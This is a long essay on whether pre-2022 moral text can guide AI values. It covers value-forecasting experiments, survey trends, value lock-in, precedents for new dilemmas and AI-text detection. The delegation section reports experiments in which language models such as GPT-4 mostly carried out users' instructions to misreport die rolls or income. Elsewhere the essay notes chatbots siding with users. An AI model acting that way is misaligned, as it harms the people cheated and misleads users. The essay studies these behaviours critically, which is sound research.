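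A second-order forecast two centuries ahead is 6F(n) − 8F(n − 1) + 3F(n − 2). It has the opposite sign from the latest answer only when a view changed and then held. Suppose one century accepts slavery (−1) and the next two condemn it (+1). The forecast is 6 − 8 − 3, or −5, a strong prediction that people will accept slavery again.

These formulas follow the theorem in the appendix. The main text states the condition behind them one order lower. If the experiments used that version, their "second-order" forecasts were straight lines and couldn't predict a change of answer either.

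### The results

The researchers combined each method with two common ways of training on preferences. Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) first trains a separate model to score answers as people would, then trains the main model to earn high scores. Direct preference optimisation (DPO) skips the scoring model and adjusts the main model directly towards the preferred answers. At each century, training either continued from the previous century's result or restarted from the original model. The scores on the prediction task, out of 45, were:

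| Method | RLHF, continued | RLHF, restarted | DPO, continued | DPO, restarted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Following only | 23.3 | 16.8 | 31.7 | 31.3 |
| First-order, one century ahead | 5.1 | 27.2 | 31.3 | 31.0 |
| Second-order, two centuries ahead | 18.1 | 29.5 | 30.1 | 29.8 |

With RLHF, the best second-order forecast scored 29.5 and the best simple follower scored 23.3. With DPO, the simple follower scored 31.7, the highest score overall, and the second-order forecast scored 30.1. First-order forecasts did not score highest with either method.

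The training method seems to have mattered more than the forecasting. Restarting raised the first-order RLHF score from 5.1 to 27.2, while the DPO scores are all within two points of each other. Some low scores may have little to do with values, because repeated training sometimes left a model unable to follow instructions, and a round without usable answers scored zero. On the co-evolving task with DPO, second-order extrapolation scored highest, at 39.0 compared with 36.7 for the follower, but neither kind of extrapolation finished with RLHF. Qiu and colleagues call all these results exploratory and far from conclusive.

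### How old the old values were

The century models are open to temporal leakage because Llama 3 was trained on a great deal of modern text before it was trained on anything from the thirteenth century. Further training can change a model's answers without erasing what it learned before. The historical texts had also passed through Mistral-7B, a modern model instructed to correct scanning errors and translate older English into modern English. A passage from 1491 about helping a dying friend now reads like recent prose, and nobody can be sure that its moral vocabulary survived.

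Leakage would make the prediction task easier, because Llama 3 was already trained on text about the later values to be predicted. It could also hide real change. The researchers report that their models reflect historical trends only weakly, and that the models of all nine centuries gave similar answers to questions about basic moral concerns. They suggest that basic morality has been fairly stable, but the answers would also be similar if all nine models had kept most of Llama 3's original values.

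The mix of sources changes from century to century, so an apparent moral shift in the texts may only reflect a shift from sermons to statutes. The researchers also had GPT-4 rate sample passages for traits such as religiosity, and trained a statistical model to extend the ratings to the whole collection. The ratings for religiosity peak in the sixteenth century, as one might expect from the Reformation. But for the twenty-first century, the statistical model predicted GPT-4's religiosity ratings less well than guessing the same rating for every passage would have.

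A vintage model would be a fairer test. Yakura and colleagues point out that asking a modern model to pretend it has an earlier cutoff does not reliably remove its later knowledge. Luo and colleagues suggest telling a vintage model about events after its cutoff and seeing how it reacts, which they call retrospective forecasting. But TypewriterLM was trained on more than two centuries of text at once, and measuring a trend requires separate readings at different dates. *Chronologic* (2026) introduces a benchmark for speaking from one particular time and place, with roles such as an Indian historian in the 1920s, and cautions that even models trained on old text may struggle to do this.

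### Forecasting from surveys

Surveys cover decades instead of centuries, but their dates are certain and they repeat the same questions. In *Beyond Static Snapshots*, Pi, Miao and colleagues (2026) used the World Values Survey, which has interviewed people in many countries since the 1980s. They divided respondents by sex, age, education and income into 28 groups in China and 23 in the United States. They then trained models to predict each group's next answer from its previous one. A second version also received major events from the years between surveys. The method improved on a plain baseline by up to 31% on questions from the training set and 34% on others.

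This is closer to a real forecast than anything in ProgressGym, but the surveys to be predicted date from 2017 and 2018, and modern models may have been trained on text about the results. The study also recorded only each group's most common answer. On a yes-or-no question, a group that moved from 51% to 90% in favour would show no change, while one that moved from 49% to 51% would seem to have reversed its view.

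Models have trouble estimating even changes that have already happened. For *Accurate in space, unreliable in time* (2026), Daryani, Bogen and Daepp asked four current models to estimate how people in 40 countries had answered ten of the survey's questions in particular years since about 1999. The models usually got the general direction right, but in the ten countries where answers had moved steadily one way, the typical estimated change was only 45 to 68% of the real one, depending on the model.

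Reversals were much harder to reproduce. Six countries, including Japan, India and Zimbabwe, had clearly moved one way and then back. Across the 24 combinations of model and country, the model reproduced the turn at the right time and at least half its size in only four. Claude placed Zimbabwe's reversal at the right survey, but its estimate was only 19% of the actual change. Predicting a reversal that nobody has written about yet must be harder still.

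### When people and models change together

ProgressGym's third task matters most if people take on the values of the AI systems they use. Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero (2026) study this in *AI Value Alignment for Evolving Social Norms*, using equations instead of century models. Each simulated person has an assistant that keeps a model of the person's values. At every step, the assistant moves this model a fraction λ of the way towards the person's actual values, V. The assistant also pulls V towards its model with strength α, while experience pulls V with strength w towards E, the values that work best in current conditions.

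If conditions change at a steady speed v and everyone moves together, the equations imply that people trail behind by

E − V = (v/w) × (1 + α/λ)

When α equals λ, an assistant doubles the lag that people would have without it. If it learns ten times more slowly, the lag is eleven times as long as without it. If the assistant's picture of human values comes from a frozen archive and never changes, λ is zero. The lag then grows without limit, because people's values keep moving more slowly than conditions do. Forecasting would help only if the forecasts were good, since an assistant that predicted the wrong values would pull people towards them.

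*The Lock-in Hypothesis* proves a related result about beliefs. People and a model that learn from each other can count the same evidence many times, and if they trust each other enough, they become confident in a false belief and hold on to it. In one version with a group of 101, this happens if each side discounts the other's reports by less than a factor of ten. Other forces pull the group away from such a belief, and how they interact with this feedback loop is an open question.

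Qiu and colleagues hope that extrapolation can break such loops by tying the AI to a prediction of what people would have come to value without its influence. An archive that ends before chatbots has an advantage for this purpose. But the prediction gets worse every year, and nobody can observe a world without chatbots to check it.

### Why a trend is not a justification

From 1907, a growing number of American states passed compulsory sterilisation laws, and in 1927 the Supreme Court upheld one of them. Someone who extended that trend in 1930 would have been right for some years to predict more sterilisations, but the accuracy of the prediction would not have justified any of them.

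This objection applies to ProgressGym because it presents its prediction score, which rewards closeness to later centuries, as a measure of progress. Treating agreement with later people as success assumes that later people were, on the whole, more often right, although the researchers say they make no assumption about the direction of progress.

A trend can still be evidence if we know what caused it. In *The Expanding Circle* (1981), the philosopher Peter Singer argues that concern for others began with relatives and small groups, and that reasoning then widened it. People who have to defend their conduct to others need reasons that don't depend on whose interests are at stake, which makes it hard to explain why a foreigner's pain, or an animal's, should count for less. On this view, the abolition of slavery counts as evidence because arguments that still convince us helped bring it about.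 Support for sterilisation fails the same test, since it relied on false claims about heredity and gave little weight to the interests of the people sterilised.

Allen Buchanan and Russell Powell are less hopeful in *The Evolution of Moral Progress* (2018). They argue that people tend to include outsiders in their moral concern when life is secure, and to exclude them when they see signs of disease, scarcity or attack. If they are right, moral gains are real but depend on conditions that a forecast would also have to predict. This fits the history that Daryani and colleagues cite, in which several former Soviet countries moved back towards traditional values after their economies collapsed in the early 1990s.

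Michele Moody-Adams argues in *The Idea of Moral Progress* (1999) that people make moral progress mainly by understanding more deeply the moral concepts they already have, such as justice, and by changing their practices to match. Wollstonecraft's case for educating women can be read this way, because her opponents already valued reason and she asked them to take it seriously in women too. If Moody-Adams is right, the arguments in an archive are its most useful part, and a method that reduces each century to +1s and −1s discards them.

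### Choosing which trend to extend

Approval of working wives rose from 55% in 1969 to 86% in 1993. Extending a straight line through those figures gives 127% in 2025, while extrapolating the logarithm of the odds gives 98%. The actual figure was 88%, because the rise had almost stopped. No one could have predicted this in 1993 from those two figures alone.

Predictions depend even more on how a trend is described than on its dates. The end of slavery, the limits on child labour and the decline of caning could all be steps towards individual freedom or towards protecting the weak. Both descriptions fit the past equally well, but they can lead to opposite predictions about euthanasia. Extending the first trend would let more dying patients choose when to die, while extending the second could mean stricter safeguards, or a ban, to protect patients who might feel pressured. An archive contains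 examples of both trends, but choosing between them takes a moral argument.

People's impressions of the trend are unreliable too. Yakura and colleagues warn that the common but poorly supported belief in moral decline can make promises to restore an idealised past more attractive. Societies also change at different speeds and in different directions. Daryani and colleagues cite research finding that values around the world have diverged over the past four decades. A single trend for humanity would therefore misrepresent many people.

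The method also can't identify new moral questions, because it extends answers to a fixed questionnaire. Qiu and colleagues suspect that entirely new concepts have been a main force behind moral progress. The term "sexual harassment", for example, came into use only in the 1970s. A model trained on text up to 1930 might have predicted growing approval of women in offices, but no trend in its answers would have produced that term or the demand that employers address the problem. Moody-Adams's account is more hopeful, since women in 1930 already had words for insult, coercion and unfairness, and a careful reader could have combined them.

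## Moral questions that text before 2022 did not address

How much older text can help with a new moral question depends on what is new about the question. Sometimes only the facts are new. In 2022 the diabetes drug semaglutide ran short because many people wanted it for weight loss, and patients asked whether someone without diabetes should be taking it. The principle that scarce medicine should go first to those who need it most was already old when doctors rationed penicillin in 1943.

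Other questions, such as those about prying, are old, but people now have far more to lose. In 1950, a gossipy neighbour might have noted when you left the house. Now a network of cameras can do the same for a whole city.

A question can also concern a relation or an object that did not exist before. Roman lawyers were certain who a child's mother was because she had given birth to it. In the 1980s doctors began to place embryos from one woman's eggs in another woman's womb, so two women could have a claim to be the mother.

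Answering the hardest questions requires a concept that people don't yet have. By the 1960s a ventilator could keep a patient's heart beating after the brain had permanently stopped working, and in 1968 a committee at Harvard Medical School proposed counting such a patient as dead. Someone who had only text from 1940 would have thought that removing the patient's heart for a transplant was murder.

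People can disagree about which kind of novelty they are facing. Anyone who thinks of a chatbot as a kind of typewriter will see nothing new in a letter it wrote.

### Precedents for four recent cases

Suppose a woman is sincerely sorry that a colleague's father has died, and she asks a chatbot to write a condolence letter, which she signs and posts. People have long used someone else's words in personal letters. In Edmond Rostand's play *Cyrano de Bergerac* (1897), the hero writes love letters for another man, and in the film *Her* (2013), the main character writes personal letters for strangers for a living. Emily Post, in her American manual *Etiquette* (1922), thought condolences too sacred for a set form and told readers to write what they truly felt. In *How to Do Things with Words* (1962), the philosopher J. L. Austin classed condolences as insincere when the person offering them feels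 no sympathy, but this woman does feel it.

The use of borrowed words in personal messages is an old moral question, but writers before 2022 had less reason to consider how much effort a message took. A printed sympathy card was quick to send, but recipients knew the sender had not written the verse. In February 2023 an office at Vanderbilt University emailed students about a shooting at another university, with a line at the bottom crediting ChatGPT. Students were angry that the staff had not themselves taken the time to reflect on the deaths, and the office apologised. A thoughtful letter is now much weaker evidence that its sender spent time on it than it used to be, even when the sender wrote every word.

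In another case, a man gives his dead mother's messages to a company, which builds a chatbot that writes as she did. She never agreed to this. In Euripides' *Alcestis*, from 438 BC, a husband promises his dying wife that he will keep a likeness of her, made by craftsmen, in his bed. An episode of the television series *Black Mirror* imagined a nearly identical case to the modern one in 2013. Eugenia Kuyda made a chatbot from a dead friend's texts in 2016. James Vlahos recorded his dying father's life story and then, with his father's agreement, made a chatbot from the recordings. In 2018 the philosophers Carl Öhman and Luciano Floridi proposed that companies should treat a dead person's data with the kind of respect museums owe human remains.

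The archive therefore contains fiction and careful argument about such chatbots. But it contains very little first-hand testimony, because hardly anyone before 2022 had lived with one for years. The archive is of limited help if the man's sister finds the chatbot unbearable and wants him to delete it, or if his small daughter grows up talking to it.

Fiction has long described people falling in love with artificial beings, from Ovid's Pygmalion, a sculptor who loves his own statue, to *Her*. In these stories the beloved usually comes alive, turns out to have a mind, or deceives the lover. Many users of companion programs know they are talking to a program and become attached anyway. Joseph Weizenbaum noticed something similar in the 1960s, when his secretary asked him to leave the room while she typed to ELIZA, his simple conversation program. Replika, a companion app released in 2017, already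 had many users before ChatGPT.

In early 2023 that company removed erotic conversation from the app. Some users wrote that their partner had changed overnight and that they were grieving. Earlier writers on marriage and friendship assumed that no third party could rewrite a person's partner, so they did not address what the company owed these users. Of the cases discussed here, this one comes closest to needing a new concept, because "product update" makes the loss sound trivial and "bereavement" implies that someone has died.

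The fourth case concerns embryo research, not AI. In September 2023 a team at the Weizmann Institute in Israel described structures grown from human stem cells, without egg, sperm or womb, that resembled a 14-day-old embryo. British law had long forbidden researchers to keep an embryo beyond 14 days, so people asked whether the limit should apply to these structures. The structures were new, but John Aach and colleagues had foreseen the question in 2017 and argued that limits should depend on morally relevant features, such as a capacity for pain, instead of on days. Specialists foresaw the question because they were working towards such structures, whereas hardly anyone seems to have planned the Replika users' loss.

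### Delegating a dishonest task

An AI agent, a program that carries out tasks on its own, might leave out some income when told to get the best result on a tax return. Law has long dealt with orders given to others. In Rome, an owner who authorised a slave's contract was fully liable for it, while one who had not was usually liable only up to the value of the fund the slave managed. Legal scholars had suggested similar rules for robots before 2022.

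Vague orders aren't new either. According to tradition, Henry II of England only asked aloud who would rid him of Archbishop Thomas Becket. Four knights then killed Becket in 1170, and the king later did public penance.

Researchers had also begun to study how machines affect moral behavior. *Delegation to artificial agents fosters prosocial behaviors in the collective risk dilemma* (2022) cites an experiment in which people who had to share money through a go-between tended to choose the one who would give away least, and a finding that people cheat about three times as much when they deal with a machine instead of a person. For *The corruptive force of AI-generated advice* (2021), researchers had GPT-2, an early language model, write advice for and against honesty. They gave either this advice or human advice to 1,572 people, who then had a chance to lie for money.

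The largest study of delegation came after ChatGPT. Köbis, Rahwan and colleagues (2025), in *Delegation to artificial intelligence can increase dishonest behaviour*, paid people one cent for every point they reported on ten rolls of a die. The rolls added up to 35, so an honest report earned 35 cents and ten false sixes earned 60. Some of the 597 participants in the first experiment reported the rolls themselves. The others instructed a simple program to do it, in one of three ways:

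| Who reported, and how | What counted as honest | Honest participants |
|---|---|---|
| The participant | Every report matched the roll | about 95% |
| A program following a rule for each number | Every rule matched the roll | about 75% |
| A program trained on examples that the participant chose | The accurate set of examples | about 50% |
| A program with a dial from "maximize accuracy" to "maximize profit" | The dial at full accuracy | about 15% |

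In a second experiment, with 801 people, those assigned to one of the programs could choose to report the rolls themselves. About half delegated, and their honesty was almost the same as in the first experiment. The researchers argue that a vague instruction lets people take the money without telling anyone to lie. The dial may exaggerate the effect, because moving it one notch from accuracy counted as cheating, whereas someone writing rules had to specify a false number. But honesty fell from 95% to 75% even without vague instructions, a drop the researchers had not expected.

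The Max Planck Institute for Human Development's *Delegation to Artificial Intelligence can increase dishonest behavior* reports a later experiment in which 390 people wrote instructions in their own words for both a human agent and a language model. In the die game, people did not clearly ask the model to cheat more often than they asked the human. But human agents carried out only 42% of the requests to cheat as much as possible, even though they earned a bonus for obeying, while GPT-4 carried out 93%. In a second game, where players declared income and the tax went to the Red Cross, the figures were 26% and 61%.

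Reminding the models that dishonesty violates fairness changed GPT-4's usual response in the die game, but GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Llama 3.3 still mostly cheated. Those three usually refused only when the researchers added an explicit ban on misreporting die rolls to the end of the user's message. All four models are from 2023 and 2024, so newer ones may behave differently.

It still seems right that people are responsible for what they order others to do. However, the law and morality of orders developed when those others were people who sometimes refused, and in this study more than half of the human agents refused to cheat fully. If an agent almost never refuses, a person who gives it a vague goal may have a duty to rule out dishonest methods explicitly. That duty is a plausible extension of the old principle, but someone had to propose it after learning how the agents behave.

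### The argument that a frozen archive is enough

Since all these cases have precedents, one could argue that moral text from before chatbots is all that anyone needs:

1. Basic moral principles change little.
2. Principles and facts together settle new cases.
3. The facts can come from recent text, where contamination matters less because people can check facts against the world.
4. Therefore no new moral text is necessary.

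If this is right, a developer could take a model's values from old text and its knowledge from new text, but each premise is open to objection.

A principle may keep its wording while its scope changes. English judges condemned rape for centuries, but the law did not treat forced sex within marriage as rape until 1991, when the House of Lords abolished the exemption for husbands. A defender of the archive can reply that the principle against forcing oneself on others never changed, and that people had failed to apply it to wives. This reply saves the first premise but weakens the second, because a principle general enough to stay the same for centuries is too general to settle much.

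Surveys are also evidence against the first premise, though less direct. Of the 40 countries that Daryani and colleagues followed from about 1999, only four stayed roughly where they were on the survey's two scales of values, which cover matters such as religion, obedience and tolerance. A duty to keep promises could be much more stable than attitudes to any of these.

The second premise assumes that the meaning of a general word determines whether it applies in any given case. Friedrich Waismann denied this in *Verifiability* (1945). He imagined a creature that looked and behaved like a cat but then grew to a gigantic size. Our concept of a cat does not determine what we should call this creature, because nobody had that possibility in mind. Waismann called this incompleteness "open texture".

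H. L. A. Hart applied the idea to rules in *The Concept of Law* (1961). A rule against vehicles in a park clearly covers cars, but it is unclear whether it covers bicycles or roller skates. Whoever wrote the rule may never have weighed quiet in the park against children's pleasure in skating. Hart argued that when the first skater arrives, someone has to choose between those interests, and that the choice makes the rule's aim more definite.

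Lon Fuller replied to Hart that people apply rules by asking what the rules are for. The House of Lords did this in 2003, when it decided whether a 1990 Act covered cloned embryos. The Act defined an embryo by reference to fertilisation, which cloning does not involve, so one judge had held that cloned embryos fell outside it. The Lords held that the Act did cover them, because Parliament had meant to regulate human embryos however they were made. Old text often records such purposes, so Fuller's point supports defenders of the archive.

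The 14-day limit is harder to apply to the embryo-like structures of 2023. It probably applies if its purpose is to protect anything with a developing human form, but it may not if its purpose is to protect whatever could become a child, since scientists do not think these structures could. Nobody in 1990 had to choose between these purposes, because every embryo then had both features.

As for the third premise, people have to decide which facts matter before they can look them up, and that decision is a moral judgment. One article about the dead mother's chatbot may explain that a company charges a monthly fee for text that a program assembles from private messages. Another may explain that a lonely man can ask his mother for advice again. Both could be accurate, but a reader of the first will probably judge the chatbot more harshly. A developer who takes facts from recent text also takes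 in the writers' choices about which facts matter, and if a chatbot helped write the text, some of those choices may be the chatbot's.

Little evidence exists on how well models make these choices themselves. *Discerning What Matters* (2025) argues that researchers rely too much on ready-made scenarios that point out the morally important features, and that they seldom check whether a model detects when it needs more information.

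### Reasoning from precedent cases

A defender of the archive can rely on cases rather than claim that principles settle them. Albert Jonsen and Stephen Toulmin set out this method in *The Abuse of Casuistry* (1988). Casuists start from a case on which nearly everyone agrees and examine how a new case resembles it and differs from it. Both men had worked in the 1970s with an American commission on medical research, whose members could often agree about a particular experiment even when they cited different principles.

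Usury is one historical example. Medieval theologians condemned charging interest, and the clearest case was a rich man who profited from a neighbour's hunger. As trade grew, casuists noticed that a merchant who lent to another merchant gave up profits he could have made with the money. They came to allow compensation for that loss but still condemned the man who exploited hunger.

The method works quite well for the dead mother's chatbot. If she had told her life story on tape and agreed to the chatbot, as Vlahos's father did, the nearest precedent would be a memoir. If her son used messages she sent a friend in confidence about her illness, that would be more like reading a private diary aloud. These comparisons give him a reason to ask what she would have wanted and to leave some messages out, and they don't require any moral text from after 2022.

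But a new case can resemble several old ones that led to different judgments. An AI companion is a little like a character in a novel, a pet, a paid escort and a spouse. A wife who discovers her husband's attachment to an AI companion could see it as a harmless hobby or as an affair. Text from before 2022 contains many judgments about hobbies and affairs, but the couple still have to decide which comparison fits.

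The history of usury also suggests that casuists used new information as well as old cases. The Jesuit Leonard Lessius, who wrote an influential treatise on justice in 1605, studied how merchants in Antwerp did business. Merchants could explain how a loan worked and why they thought it fair to charge for one. Their reasons for thinking it fair are moral data, and much of that data was new.

Casuistry also gained a bad reputation. In his *Provincial Letters* of 1656 and 1657, Blaise Pascal mocked Jesuits who could find a respectable precedent for almost anything a penitent wanted to do. Cheng and colleagues found that many chatbots tend to take their user's side. Such a chatbot could search a large archive for precedents that justify what its user wants to do.

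### Traditions with closed texts

Some religious and legal traditions treat a text as closed and still give rulings on things its writers never saw. The Torah forbids lighting a fire on the Sabbath, and the Mishnah, a collection of rabbinic law from about the year 200, lists 39 kinds of forbidden work. When electricity arrived, rabbis discussed it in responsa, their written answers to questions about Jewish law. Most treated the glowing wire of a light bulb as fire.

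Rabbis disagreed about electrical devices that do not glow. Avraham Yeshaya Karelitz argued that closing an electric circuit was a kind of building, which the Mishnah forbids on the Sabbath. Shlomo Zalman Auerbach rejected the comparison, though he respected the established custom of not using electricity on that day. Both had mastered the same texts, which limited the arguments they could make but did not settle which was right. In a famous Talmudic story, a majority of rabbis overrule a voice from heaven, reasoning that the Torah is no longer in heaven and people must interpret it.

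Many Muslim jurists extend the law by *qiyas*, or analogy. A jurist identifies the reason for a known ruling and applies the ruling to any new case where the same reason holds. The Quran forbids wine, for example, and if the reason is that wine intoxicates, other intoxicants are forbidden too. In 1511 an assembly in Mecca condemned coffee, partly on medical testimony about its effects. The government in Cairo soon softened the ban, and eventually people generally accepted coffee. The analogy with wine depended on what coffee does to people, which nobody could learn from the Quran.

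Wael Hallaq argued in 1984 that Muslim jurists never stopped reasoning independently. Historians had previously said that jurists stopped by about the tenth century and only repeated their predecessors after that. If Hallaq is right, the law kept up with new circumstances because jurists went on writing.

Originalists in the United States hold that the words of the Constitution keep the meaning they had for the public when it was adopted. In June 2022 the Supreme Court ruled that gun laws must fit the country's historical tradition. A lower court then struck down a ban on guns for people under domestic-violence orders because it found no comparable law from the founding period. In 2024 the Supreme Court reversed that decision by eight votes to one. Chief Justice John Roberts wrote that the earlier decisions did not imply "a law trapped in amber", and he compared the ban with old laws against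 people who threatened others. Clarence Thomas, who had written the 2022 opinion, was the only dissenter and disagreed with Roberts about what the history required.

All three traditions kept up with new questions mainly through living interpreters. The text still limited what those interpreters could decide. For example, a rabbi ruling on the use of electricity on the Sabbath could not abolish the Sabbath. But none of these traditions depends on a fixed set of texts, because each ruling becomes part of what later interpreters read.

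A language model in the interpreter's place can draw analogies. But Auerbach also lived among people who used electricity every day, and they could tell him when a ruling caused hardship or ask another rabbi. A model trained only on the archive would have no information about the circumstances it was ruling on, and a model that learned about them from recent text would have difficulty deciding which facts matter.

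### Value lock

*On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots* (Bender, Gebru and colleagues, 2021) introduced the term "value-lock" for the risk that technology built on language models will entrench older, less inclusive views. Social movements try to change how people talk, and a model trained on text from before the change will keep the earlier way of talking. The paper gives the example of Wikipedia, whose editors wrote about shootings of Black people sooner and more often as the Black Lives Matter movement grew. They also created or updated articles about earlier shootings. A copy of Wikipedia from before the movement would therefore lack later events and describe earlier ones differently.

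Value lock occurs when a model keeps older values after society's have changed. "On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots" (2021) argued that newer text would not fully solve this problem, because movements that the news media neglect leave few traces in any corpus. The paper also predicted that even large companies could not afford to retrain their models often enough. Companies have since released new models several times a year, though they seldom disclose how much of the training they repeat. A developer who chose a frozen archive as the only source of values would cause value lock on purpose, regardless of the cost of retraining.

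*Societal Alignment Frameworks Can Improve LLM Alignment* (2025) gives the example of remote work, which many employers considered unprofessional before the COVID-19 pandemic and now accept. A model trained mainly on earlier text could repeat the old prejudice. An archive that ends in November 2022 includes the pandemic, so a model trained on it would avoid this mistake, but not similar mistakes about norms that changed later. The paper also notes that researchers have done far more work on updating a model's facts than on updating its values.

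Current models show some signs of lagging behind changes in people's values. Daryani and colleagues asked four models how people in a country would answer the World Values Survey, without naming a year, and looked for the past survey that best matched each answer. On average, the best match was older than the country's latest survey by 4.5 years for Gemini, 4.7 for Qwen, 6.0 for GPT and 7.0 for Claude. Naming the year of the latest survey did not bring the models' answers closer to that survey's results.

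These figures probably overstate the lag. The best match can be older than the latest survey but never newer, so random errors also look like a lag. Choosing a survey at random would give an average lag of 1 survey in the countries with three surveys, which were most of them, and 1.5 in the rest, which had four. The models' average lags ranged from 0.67 to 0.97. Averaged over all countries, each model's answers were still closest to the latest survey.

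*On the Alignment of Large Language Models with Global Human Opinion* (2025) also suggests that models lean towards recent opinion. One explanation it offers is that the people who rate answers during later training are alive now and reward views like their own. If so, a model pretrained on an old archive could still pick up some current values from its raters, and the developer would then be relying on new moral data from a small group of people.

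Value lock can be hard to notice from inside. In their model of people and personal assistants, Tomašev and colleagues set the probability that someone uses the assistant at

P = e^(−γd²)

where d is the distance between the person's values and the assistant's picture of them, and γ is how strongly people react to a mismatch. The formula does not include how well those values suit current conditions. A person and an assistant who agree will therefore go on working together even after both have lost touch with the world around them, which the researchers call a "trust trap". This is an assumption of their model and not a finding about real users. But people do tend to trust advice they agree with, so satisfied users would be poor evidence that an archive is keeping up.

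### Tests on later dilemmas

The most direct test of the archive would be to compare people's answers to moral questions that arose after 2022 began with those of a model trained only on text from before then. No one appears to have published such a test. The posts from 2025 in *The Fragility Of Moral Judgment In Large Language Models* do not provide one, because they come from a forum where most quarrels are new examples of old questions. A model that correctly judges a dispute over a wedding invitation might still misjudge one over a chatbot made to imitate a dead mother.

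When researchers call a moral dilemma new, they often mean only that it is newly written. *On the Context Sensitivity of LLM Moral Judgment* (2026) avoids classic puzzles about runaway trolleys and crowded lifeboats because they are probably in models' training data. It instead uses MoralChoice, a dataset of newly written scenarios. But each scenario is based on one of the philosopher Bernard Gert's moral rules, and the researchers kept only those in which raters agreed that exactly one of the two actions broke the rule. When a moral question is itself new, people often cannot yet agree on which action breaks a rule.

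Yakura and colleagues chose their twelve topics from about 420 old survey questions and deliberately excluded any topic that would not have made sense to someone before 1930. Their results therefore show how Talkie answers questions of its own time.

*Beyond Verdicts*, by Snoswell, Kilov and Lazar, surveys 69 papers on the moral competence of language models and finds that the field mostly checks whether models agree with people about prepared scenarios. According to the University of Alabama at Birmingham, one of its philosophers and researchers from Google DeepMind argue in *Nature* that current tests cannot establish moral competence. They want evidence of how and why a model reaches its answer. Such evidence would be especially useful for new questions on which people have not settled, because testers could still judge whether the model had noticed the sister's distress or the mother's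 missing consent.

Testers would also need people's own reasons and verdicts on the new questions for comparison, so they would have to find out who had asked a chatbot before answering.

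## Detecting AI assistance in opinion writing

To compare a model's answers with people's own, researchers would have to exclude any answers that a chatbot helped write. AI-text detectors can find some of these, but they rely on wording alone, so they are much better at recognising a letter that a model composed than one in which a person put a model's argument into their own words.

### How detectors work

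Pangram, a commercial detector that many recent studies use, is a trained classifier. Its developers train a program on texts labeled "human" or "AI", adjusting its weights until it can predict the labels. Such examples are easy to get because, as Rajendhran, Choi and colleagues (2026) point out in *IdeaLens*, developers can take human text from before ChatGPT and have models generate AI text on demand. A trained classifier can use any difference between the two sets, so it tends to be accurate on text that resembles its examples and unpredictable on other text.

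Binoculars, a free detector, needs no labelled examples. It uses perplexity, which measures how badly a language model predicts a text. Models tend to choose likely words, so their text usually has a lower perplexity than a person's. But perplexity also depends on the subject. *DACTYL* (2025) gives the example of a chatbot asked to write a few sentences about a capybara astrophysicist. Its answer combines words that rarely occur together, so the perplexity is high even though a machine wrote it.

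Binoculars corrects for this with a second model. *The Rise of AI-Generated Content in Wikipedia* (2024) gives the score for a text s as:

B(s) = log PPL₁(s) / log X-PPL₁,₂(s)

*Spotting LLMs With Binoculars* (2024), the paper that introduced the method, defines the score as a ratio. The numerator is the average of −log P over the text's tokens, where P is the probability that the first model gave to the token that came next. The denominator, called the cross-perplexity, averages the second model's −log P over every possible next token at each position, weighted by the first model's probabilities. An odd subject raises both numbers, so the score can stay the same. For instance, if the numerator rises from 2 to 3 and the denominator from 2.5 to 3.75, the score stays at 0.8. Binoculars classifies a text as AI-generated if its score is below a chosen threshold.

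Watermark detection needs the help of the company that runs the model. In a common design, a secret key splits the vocabulary into a green half and a red half before each token, and the model slightly favours green. Anyone with the key can count the green tokens. For a text of T tokens, G of them green, the test statistic is:

z = (G − T/2) / √(T/4)

Human writing should contain about as many green tokens as red ones. A text with 130 green tokens out of 200 has a z-score of 4.2, which fewer than one human text in 50,000 would reach. A shorter text with the same proportion, 26 out of 40, has a z-score of only 1.9, and about one human text in 25 of that length would have at least that many green tokens.

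The watermark test can't detect text from a model that doesn't add the watermark. When Janga and Zhan (2026) applied it to unwatermarked AI text in *How Short Is Too Short?*, it flagged that text no more often than human text. Unless every company adds a watermark, a collector of letters can't treat a missing one as a sign of human writing. A model that only corrects someone's grammar also chooses few of the tokens, so it leaves a faint watermark at best.

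### Accuracy on generated and edited text

The best detectors now make few mistakes on fully generated text. Across a range of benchmarks, Rajendhran and colleagues found that Pangram 4 flagged 97.3% of AI texts and 0.3% of human ones. In a smaller check, *Synthetic Sources?* (2026) tested the detectors Pangram and GPTZero on 200 human texts and 200 texts from recent models, including Reddit posts. Neither made a mistake, although a detector with a 1% error rate would have a 13% chance of a perfect score on 200 texts. Free detectors do less well. Pangram's open model and Binoculars each caught about 72% of the fully generated English texts in a benchmark that Visokay and colleagues used. Most of those texts came from models from around 2023.

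Results for edited text vary much more. *Why AI Detection Fails for Academic Integrity* (2026) tested Pangram and GPTZero on scientific abstracts that a model had lightly edited. The table orders these results and others by how much of the wording came from a model.

| What the model did | Detector | Share flagged | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rewrote essays but kept their content | Pangram 4 | 94.3% | Rajendhran and colleagues |
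| Wrote most of a text together with a person | Pangram's open model | 94.2% | Visokay and colleagues |
| Wrote most of a text together with a person | Binoculars | 34.1% | Visokay and colleagues |
| Lightly edited abstracts | Pangram | 64–80% | *Why AI Detection Fails for Academic Integrity* |
| Lightly edited abstracts | GPTZero | 38–49% | *Why AI Detection Fails for Academic Integrity* |
| Made minor corrections to essays | Pangram 4 | 54.6% | Rajendhran and colleagues |
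| Supplied an outline that a person wrote from | Pangram 4 | 8.0% | Rajendhran and colleagues |

A rate of 54.6% is too low for a collector who wants text that no model has touched, because nearly half of the corrected essays would be missed, but too high for one who wants people's own opinions, because more than half of a set of essays whose content is entirely human would be lost. Researchers also disagree about what counts as AI text. Desai, Bölöni-Turgut and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier models need only one text*, note that benchmarks count a text as edited even if a model changed only 2% of its words, while Pangram uses its "AI-assisted" label only above a certain amount of editing.

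Counting partial AI use also causes more false alarms. *AI-written admissions essays are widespread but penalized* (2026) tested Pangram and GPTZero on essays that applicants had submitted before ChatGPT's release. Both detectors rarely labeled these essays "AI", but Pangram's error rate was much higher when the researchers also counted "mixed" labels.

Accuracy also depends on which model wrote the text. In *Large Language Model Turnover Undermines Screening for Artificial Intelligence-Assisted Scientific Writing*, Nakajima and Mizuno (2026) took scientific abstracts from 2009 to 2018 and had 23 language model versions reduce each one to its key points and write it out again. Pangram 3.3.2 wrongly flagged one of 5,000 original abstracts. It missed 6.5% of the rewrites by GPT-5 but 79.8% of those by Muse Glimmer, an open model that Meta released in August 2026.

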